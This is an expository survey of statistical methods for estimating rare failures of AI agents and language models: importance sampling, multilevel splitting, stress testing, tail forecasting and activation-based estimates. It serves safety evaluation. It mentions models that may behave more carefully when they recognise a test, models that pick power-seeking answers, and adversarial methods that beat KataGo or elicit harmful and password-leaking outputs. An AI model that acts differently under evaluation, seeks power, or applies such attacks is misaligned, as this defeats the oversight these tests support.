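Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability f(x) that the agent would fail from starting condition x. The finished agent failed too rarely for the network to learn much from it, so they used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could account for differences between versions of the agent.

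To search for a fall, the tester draws 10,000 random poses, picks the one with the highest predicted failure probability and runs the agent from there. If the agent stays standing, the tester draws a new batch. The search for car crashes works the same way with batches of 1,000 tracks. These are the median results for five agents of each kind:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
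| Episodes per failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to a failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

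A simpler search replays the conditions that caused failures during training. It typically found a failure in a humanoid agent within about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell from other poses.

### Turning failures into a rate

Importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues used in training, can also correct a test for the deliberate choice of dangerous conditions. Let P(x) be the probability of condition x in use, and let f\*(x) be the agent's true chance of failing there. If the tester draws conditions from a different distribution Q, the failure probability is

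$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,f^*(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,f^*(x).$$

The tester therefore gives each failure a weight of P(x)/Q(x) and averages over all n test episodes:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

where C_i is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average for any Q that includes every condition in which the agent can fail. Its variance, however, depends heavily on Q:

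$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f^*(x)}{Q(x)} - p^2\right].$$

The variance is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f\*(x). Since nobody knows f\*, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor f in its place.

Suppose a car meets ice on 1% of its trips:

| | Icy road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips in use, P | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of a crash, f\* | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
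| P × √f\* | 0.00100 | 0.00099 |
| Best share of tests, Q | about 50% | about 50% |
| Weight of each crash, P/Q | 0.02 | 1.98 |

In 10,000 test trips, the car would crash about 50 times on ice and probably never on a dry road. The estimate would be 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is very close to the true rate. Its standard error would be about a fifth of the rate. Random testing would need about 25 times as many trips to be equally precise.

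The estimate is less reliable if the predictor does not account for a cause of crashes. Suppose low sun also makes the car crash on one dry trip in 10,000, so that the true crash rate is about 2 in 10,000. The 5,000 dry test trips would include no such crash 61% of the time, and the estimate would then be about half the true rate. A single dry crash would raise the estimate to about 3 in 10,000. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would usually be too low.

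Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes they needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three. Importance sampling reduced the number from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for failure search, because a search can end after one failure, while an accurate estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

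Estimates of this quality can still help a developer choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. By the end of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. Importance sampling identified a version more than three times as reliable as a random pick from those 36. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so deploying the last version would have been a poor choice.

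### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The predictor works if some conditions are difficult for every version of the agent. In the ideal case, the failure probability is the product of two factors:

$$f^*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where g is the difficulty of condition x and h is the overall failure rate of version θ. Weak agents then provide plenty of data about g. An error in h does no harm, because it changes the predictions for all conditions by the same factor and leaves Q unchanged.

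This is plausible for a humanoid that starts off balance, but less so for a tail-risk strategy that appears late in training. An early version of the car might drive slowly and crash on sharp bends because it steers badly, while the finished car might steer well, drive fast and crash on ice. A predictor trained on the early version would direct the tests to sharp bends and rate a straight, icy road as safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions.

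Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a similar assumption on language models that write code. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to avoid security flaws, and then constructed less safe versions by reversing the effect of the fine-tuning. If p_M(u) is the original model's probability for the next token u (a word or part of a word) and p_N(u) is the fine-tuned model's, the altered version uses

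$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\left[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)\right] - \log Z_\alpha.$$

Z_α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here α is an adjustable setting, not a tail level. Setting it to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and positive values give versions that are less safe than either. If fine-tuning made an insecure token ten times less likely, each increase of 1 in α makes it ten times more likely, before the adjustment by Z_α.

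In one example, the model had to compare two passwords without revealing information through how long the comparison took. The fine-tuned model almost always did this correctly, but with the dial at 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers contained this timing flaw.

Reichherzer and colleagues then estimated the fine-tuned model's failure rate from such a batch, both by reweighting the failures with importance sampling and by extrapolation. To extrapolate, they used the failures' token probabilities to estimate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes as the dial turns, and assumed that it keeps changing at that pace down to −1. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

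Reweighting was accurate when the less safe version made the same mistakes as the safer one, and could be badly wrong otherwise. These are four of the 12 results for longer pieces of code:

| Share of the safer model's failures that also appeared in the less safe version | Measured failure rate | Extrapolation ÷ measured rate | Reweighting ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
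| 12% | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 1.9 in 10,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, reweighting underestimated the failure rate by a factor of almost 80. A tester would have had no warning, because calculating the overlap requires the direct measurements that reweighting is meant to avoid. A large gap between the reweighting and extrapolation estimates would be suspicious, but extrapolation can also be inaccurate, as in the second and third rows.

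### Measuring nearly perfect language models

Even for a single, fixed question, rare harmful answers occur often enough to matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

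Testers of a driving agent can sample icy roads more often, but text has no obvious equivalent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that classical methods for choosing the sampling distribution Q rely on strong modelling assumptions and simple structure. Angell and colleagues instead make harmful answers more likely by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. To keep this unsafe version close to the original, they can blend the two models or switch to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

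Small changes in wording could also change the risk enormously. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but the chance was 19% for the worst of 25 innocent rewordings. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will behave with real users. The smallest estimates are also hard to check, because 10,000 direct samples can't confirm a probability of one in a million.

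*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied variation between prompts by changing the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The failures clustered on particular values. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 81% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when an area was 35.

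Kim and colleagues exploited this pattern with the cross-entropy method. The tester starts with random versions of a problem, finds the names and numbers most common among the failures, and samples those more often in the next round. After ten rounds, the tester uses importance weights to correct the failure rate for this uneven sampling. In the best case, the method matched the precision of random testing with 156 times fewer runs, but most reductions were less than tenfold. In that best case, an answer counted as wrong only if the majority vote of 16 attempts was wrong. With four attempts on the same problem, the method needed almost as many runs as random testing, because random slips hid the pattern.

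The method distinguished between models that looked almost identical on ordinary tests. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 25 times in 100,000 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 61 times. But the cross-entropy method needs some failures to start with, and it keeps sampling at random if the early rounds contain none. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse.

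Importance weighting is also harder with agents that take many steps, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the original agent is 10% less likely than the unsafe version to take each of 100 steps, the episode's weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Small differences between the two agents can therefore produce very uneven weights, and a few episodes may dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations with several turns, but their experiments used single questions.

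### Multilevel splitting

A tester may have no weaker agent to learn from, but may be able to measure how close an agent came to failing. Multilevel splitting uses such a risk score to break one rare event into a series of more common ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the basic formula. If s is the risk score and failure means reaching a threshold τ, then

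$$P(s\ge\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1}),$$

where the levels L_k rise from minus infinity to τ. A probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, becomes four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied the method to runaway responses, which waste computing power. They began with 1,000 artificial prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses. They then made small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that made the response shorter than the current threshold, until they had 1,000 prompts again. Repeating this process produced longer and longer responses.

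For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. The procedure used 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such response.

This probability applies only to the artificial prompts, which a formula generated from random numbers. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. When Eshra and colleagues used a different language model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. They present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

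Splitting can also work within a single response. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) paused a model at intervals, copied the unfinished responses that seemed most likely to become toxic and dropped some of the others. Each copy carried a share of the original's weight, so the estimate was correct on average no matter how they chose which responses to copy.

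That guarantee still allows individual estimates to be far off. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, sorting the unfinished responses at random gave an estimate of exactly zero in 91% of runs. Sorting them by the best signal, which combined the model's internal activations early in the story with a toxicity score later on, made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The toxicity score alone made it less than half as efficient, probably because the opening words of a story contain few clues about its ending.

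Some failures have no useful risk score. Agent B has a rare loss of 1,000 but no near misses in its returns, so a tester who split on returns would have nothing to select. The tester would need a different score, such as, for a car, how much grip its tyres have left.

The best estimator also depends on which errors matter most. Parulekar and Liu compared methods on small models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Searches through possible inputs often found no example of the event, so they gave an estimate of zero. Among the methods that did better, splitting was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. A safety team may reasonably prefer to overestimate the risk.

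### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to find the most likely way for a system to fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes an adversary that controls the environment in a simulator. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement, and the system under test responds. The simulator then outputs how likely the disturbance was and whether the system has failed.

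The adversary learns by reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains the standard reward, which has roughly this form:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the system fails},\\ -d & \text{if the simulation ends without a failure},\\ \log p(x_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance x_t, d is the distance by which the system avoided failure, and R_E is a constant that is usually zero. The adversary can use d to search towards a failure before it has found one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary earns a higher reward for a crash that needs two disturbances with a probability of 1 in 100 each than for one that needs ten with a probability of 1 in 10 each.

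The best-known application is ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype, and that the researchers passed these findings on to the development team. They also ran a differential version of the test, which compared ACAS X with the existing system, TCAS, and increased their confidence that ACAS X would be safer. These results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the American aviation standards organisation RTCA accepted.

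Comparing a new system with a simple reference policy is particularly useful for detecting tail-risk strategies. Some encounters may be so difficult that any system would fail, but if the new system crashes where the reference policy does not, that is evidence of a weakness in the new system.

An agent's probability of failure is the total across all paths to failure, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path. If the most likely path has a probability of 1 in a billion, a million other paths with a probability of 1 in a trillion each still add up to 1 in a million. A search may also miss the most likely path, depending on the algorithm it uses. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than an older tree-search method did.

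### How trained adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

An adversary can be far more effective when it is free to behave in unlikely ways. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at settings that make it stronger than any human.

In the most successful attack, the adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and gradually surrounds it. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, and loses a large part of the board. More computation did not solve the problem, as the attack could still succeed when KataGo's search used ten million steps per move. One of the researchers learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

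KataGo became superhuman by playing a huge number of games against itself. Strong players rarely build these rings, so the weakness barely affected its average results. The weakness also seems to bring no advantage in other games, so it is more like a repeatable error than a tail-risk strategy. But it shows that an agent with an excellent record can still lose almost every time under specific conditions that an opponent can create at will.

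The Go case also shows why a failure probability needs a stated set of conditions. KataGo's chance of losing in this way is tiny against ordinary opponents but close to one against someone who knows the attack. A car mostly faces hazards such as weather that aren't designed to make it fail, while a language model faces people who deliberately look for its weaknesses. For such a system, a determined search for failures may be more informative than an average over typical users.

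As of 2024, the weakness behind this attack had no tested fix, even though it was known and narrow. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training it over several rounds against new adversaries, and replacing its network with a different design. Some worked against the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained afresh against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were still variations on the ring.

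### Unrealistic failures and unsuccessful searches

A stress test can find failures that would never happen in practice. For example, an adversary that controls a simulated pedestrian can make the pedestrian run into a car that had no chance to stop. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* calls for more realistic pedestrians and a stricter definition of failure. Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing every test condition from the simulator's usual distribution, so any failure they found could also have occurred in random testing. Importance weights also help because they give very unlikely conditions very little weight, but they require a good estimate of how likely each condition is.

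Physical tests are more realistic but allow fewer trials. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers a limit of 50 real trials for a robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes. At that rate, 50 random trials would contain no failure 98% of the time, so the tester has to choose the conditions in advance, using a model that may be wrong.

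An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret than a successful one. Anyone who had tested Tseng and colleagues' defended programs with only the old adversary could have concluded that the weakness was gone, when the test would have shown only that one adversary had failed.

Even a search with proper importance weights can leave a tester with less assurance than random testing. Suppose the car from the earlier example completes all 10,000 test trips without a crash, half of them on ice. If the tester judges dry roads only by the 5,000 dry trips, the crash rate on dry roads could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Nearly all real trips are dry, so the upper bound on the overall crash rate is also about 6 in 10,000. For 10,000 random trips without a crash, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. Concentrating on ice gives a better estimate only if the tester was right that crashes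 happen mainly there.

Stress tests also rely on the agent behaving as it would in use. A language model that can recognise a test might act more carefully during it, and the strange prompts produced by a search may be especially easy to recognise as tests. Importance weights can't correct for this, because they adjust only for how often each condition occurs.

Testers can make tests less recognisable by taking them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers took past conversations with personal details removed, had a new model write the next response and checked it for misbehaviour. Developers can then publish the rates they expect and compare them with the rates observed after release. But Eshra and colleagues point out that this method, like any direct sampling, loses precision when failures are very rare. The method is hardest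 to apply to agents that use tools. For example, to replay a step in which an agent edited a customer database, the tester may have to restore the database to its state at that moment.

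## Statistical forecasts: estimating failures that testing has not produced

A test that produces no failures can still produce near misses. Suppose two language models each refuse the same 1,000 harmful requests. The first model's riskiest request had a one-in-a-billion chance of getting it to comply, and the second's had a one-in-10,000 chance. Both models have zero failures, but a risk score for each request shows that the second is more likely to fail. If the highest scores rise in a regular pattern as more requests are tested, a tester can extend the pattern to estimate how risky the worst request in a million would be.

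Engineers estimate floods larger than any on record in much the same way. Both methods use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values behaves. Unlike a stress test, such a forecast doesn't require anyone to produce the failure, but the forecaster has to assume that the unseen part of the tail follows the same pattern as the observed part.

### A line through the ten highest scores

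Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this idea to language models. Their starting point is a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one response to the query shows the behaviour in question. They convert it to a risk score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and one half gives 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries with a score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction falls along a straight line:

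$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The tester computes the scores of m evaluation queries and fits the line to the ten highest. Setting S to 1/n then gives a forecast of the score that one query in n will exceed:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Extreme value theory gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type because a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, and searching through more queries resembles further optimisation. Because this argument relies on an analogy, the evidence for the line is mostly how well it forecasts.

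This table shows a forecast with invented numbers. A developer tests 1,000 queries and fits a line through the ten highest scores. The first two rows are points on that line, and the other rows are extrapolated from it.

| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

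On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries moves the riskiest query's failure probability a third of the way to 1. The probability rises from 10⁻⁶ at 100 queries to 10⁻⁴ at 1,000, 10⁻²·⁶⁷ at 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ at 100,000. Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 evaluation queries would almost certainly reveal no failure, yet the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce a failure about once in 60 attempts.

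The same line gives two other estimates. A query that elicits a failure at least half the time should turn up about once in 2.4 billion queries. If the model answers each of 100,000 queries once, the chance of at least one failure is roughly one in ten. That is several times the risk from the worst query alone, because many slightly less risky queries add to it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

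Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, which had not been trained to refuse. A language model wrote 100,000 queries requesting harmful information about each of 19 dangerous substances. In most of the experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would give one specific harmful answer, word for word. The model's token probabilities give this number in a single pass, however small it is, whereas estimating a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of responses.

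They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. These are the average errors for the riskiest query in a deployment, in orders of magnitude:

| Evaluation queries | Deployment queries | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
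| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

Across all settings, the line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten, but each pairing of substance and model allowed only one such forecast because 100,000 queries are not enough for two.

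Some of the forecasts were far off. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. The method produces a single number with no margin of error, so a developer can't tell from it whether a given forecast is one of the inaccurate ones.

A second set of tests came closer to ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 instructions of the kind developers give a model, such as to act as an assistant for a medical business. They measured how likely the model was, under each instruction, to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, for example one that increased its own power. The line's forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most needed when no evaluation instruction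 has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the line's advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

The fixed harmful answer is a weak point, because a model can express the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues also tried sampling 100 to 500 responses per query and searching them for a keyword. The scores still followed a roughly straight line, but this is expensive and can't measure a probability much below one in 500. Angell and colleagues filled this gap with their estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. If F(τ) is the fraction of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

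$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

In one test, 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests were divided at random, and the 30% used for evaluation gave accurate predictions for the other 70%. This was an easy test because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, with 25 rewordings per request, almost every request had versions in both.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors of the straight-line forecast come from. For the highest score in a deployment, and counting a forecast that is too high as a positive error,

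$$\text{error} \approx \text{rank noise} + \text{curvature} - \text{missing inputs}.$$

Rank noise arises because nobody knows how rare the top evaluation scores are. The standard procedure plots the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. But averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest of 1,000 random scores is about a one-in-1,780 event. The procedure therefore makes scores appear to rise faster with rarity than they do, so forecasts tend to be too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. Rank noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scaling factor.

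The shape of the curve depends on the model. A straight line overestimates scores at the extremes if their rise is slowing there, and underestimates them if it is speeding up.

The third error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, such as icy roads when every evaluation trip was on dry roads. Adding more dry trips would make the forecast more precise but no more correct. This error always makes the forecast too low and is the most likely to hide a tail-risk strategy.

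It is hard to predict which error will dominate. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse examples, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050, a deployment only eight times as large, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

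For other scores from the same dataset, the error went the other way. Forecasts of response length and of a toxicity rating were too high on average, probably because these scores approach a ceiling that the straight-line fit doesn't account for. For one version of the offensive-word score, the direction of the error depended on the amount of data. With deployments ten times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

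### False positives in tail statistics

A tester might hope to check the shape of the tail before extending it. Extreme value theory has a standard measure for this, the tail index ξ. Among scores above a high threshold, the fraction that exceed it by more than y is approximately

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where σ sets the scale. A straight-line forecast corresponds to ξ = 0. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that the scores have an upper limit.

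Estimating ξ takes a lot of data. With N scores above the threshold, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√N, so ten scores give an error of roughly 0.3. An error of that size greatly changes the invented forecast. If the one-in-100 score and the scale stay fixed, the riskiest of 100,000 queries would succeed about once in 3,900 attempts at ξ = −0.3, once in 60 at ξ = 0, and 79% of the time at ξ = 0.3. Ten scores are too few to distinguish between these cases. The straight-line method avoids estimating ξ by assuming it is 0.

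In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether ξ can distinguish language models that have practically the same mean score and the same CVaR, the average of the worst tenth of scores. Before the main runs, Zhou set five checks that any positive result had to pass: the compared models had to match in mean and in CVaR, enough scores had to exceed the threshold, the formula had to fit them, and the estimate had to stay stable when the threshold moved. Four models then each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier rated the toxicity of the completions.

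The checks rejected the claim, and on the way they caught three results that looked like discoveries:

- In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The formula had fitted the pilot data well, so a test of fit alone would have let the result through.
- All four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. The classifier's ratings can't exceed 1, and many toxic responses had piled up just below that limit. After Zhou converted the ratings to a scale without limits, ξ was close to zero.
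- With the threshold at the 97th percentile, two models differed by 0.139, enough to count as a finding. No pair differed enough at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th.

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model. If the threshold marks off the top 5% of scores, that takes about 31,400 prompts.

The rejection is good grounds for distrusting a tail index estimated from a small sample, but it doesn't establish that tails have the same shape. Only one pair of models matched in both mean and CVaR, and they differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.1. Even a true difference of exactly 0.1 would have passed less than half the time. The test of a second scoring method, based on how improbable a judge model found each response, ended earlier because the formula did not fit the scores at all. Zhou has not yet shown that the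 checks would accept a real difference in data from language models.

### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the evaluation set's highest scores, compare it with the deployment's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce

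$$\sum_j w_j\left(\hat Q_j - Y_j\right)^2.$$

Here Y_j is the j-th highest deployment score, Q̂_j is the forecast for it, and w_j is a weight. The sum covers the deployment scores too rare to appear in the evaluation set. Another penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The method was tested in two settings where a rare, dangerous kind of input is usually missing from the evaluation set. In a password game, a small language model has to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 is an optimised attack, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none, but a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. In a gridworld, a reinforcement-learning agent has to reach a goal, and about one layout in 670 is full of traps. The risk score in the gridworld is the agent's expected regret, the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible.

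For comparison, Schwarzer and Niekum trained other models simply to reduce the risk, or in the gridworld to maximise return. They also tried calibration, which corrects the forecast by a formula learned from earlier errors. The table gives the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords and layouts:

| Approach | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |
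| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the gridworld, forecastability training did better than ordinary training for high return only with calibration. It also raised the agent's mean return by 27% and cut its worst regret to less than a third of the original value.

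### Is a forecastable tail safer?

A forecastable model can still be unsafe. For example, a model that leaked its password half the time on every prompt would be perfectly forecastable. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained on the forecast error with no safeguard and a fixed split of the prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

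Their main method prevents this by blocking any part of an update that would raise a risk score. With this in place, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Direct training reduced it by about as much, but the resulting forecast was much less accurate, so the safety gain doesn't depend on better forecasting. The benefit of a forecastable tail is a better basis for deciding whether to deploy the model.

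The password score depends only on the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained versions leaked it in none.

Their first experiments on toxic user prompts failed in a different way. The forecasts improved and the measured risk fell, but the models they checked no longer gave usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. They had applied the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour to the wrong token. Gentler training with the penalty on the correct token reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

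Forecastability training also needs examples of the danger. It improved the forecasts for missing kinds of input because the large training sets contained them, so developers can't rely on it for a danger they never thought to include. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful to developers who collect a large amount of data once and then need many forecasts from small evaluation sets.

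### Estimates from a model's activations

Risk scores come from a model's outputs, but its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) contain more information. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether using activations improves estimates of rare outputs. They fed small language models random text from eight formally defined sources, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They first measured these probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

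Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works without an example of the model producing the token. It records the activations just before the output layer and splits each set into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real runs into more than four billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the token.

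Suppose the car crashes only when its speed is in the top 1% and its grip is in the bottom 1%, and 1,000 trips contain no crash. Pairing the speed from each trip with the grip from every trip gives a million combinations, of which 10 × 10 = 100 are crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 1 in 10,000. This estimate is right if speed and grip are independent, too high if the car slows down on ice, and too low if it drives faster there.

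In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling did best and the decomposition second. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing a constant. But the ranking depended partly on how they scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

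The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Since some methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers for other tokens. A developer facing a real rare failure would have no such answers. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment, and methods based on activations scored best.

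One of these, introduced in the same paper, applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. It moves the activations in small steps towards a point where the target token ranks first, while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. The decomposition tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events, because the two parts of an activation are uncorrelated by construction but can still depend on each other in more complicated ways. The fitted distribution used in splitting may similarly be wrong in the tail, which made some of its estimates far too low.

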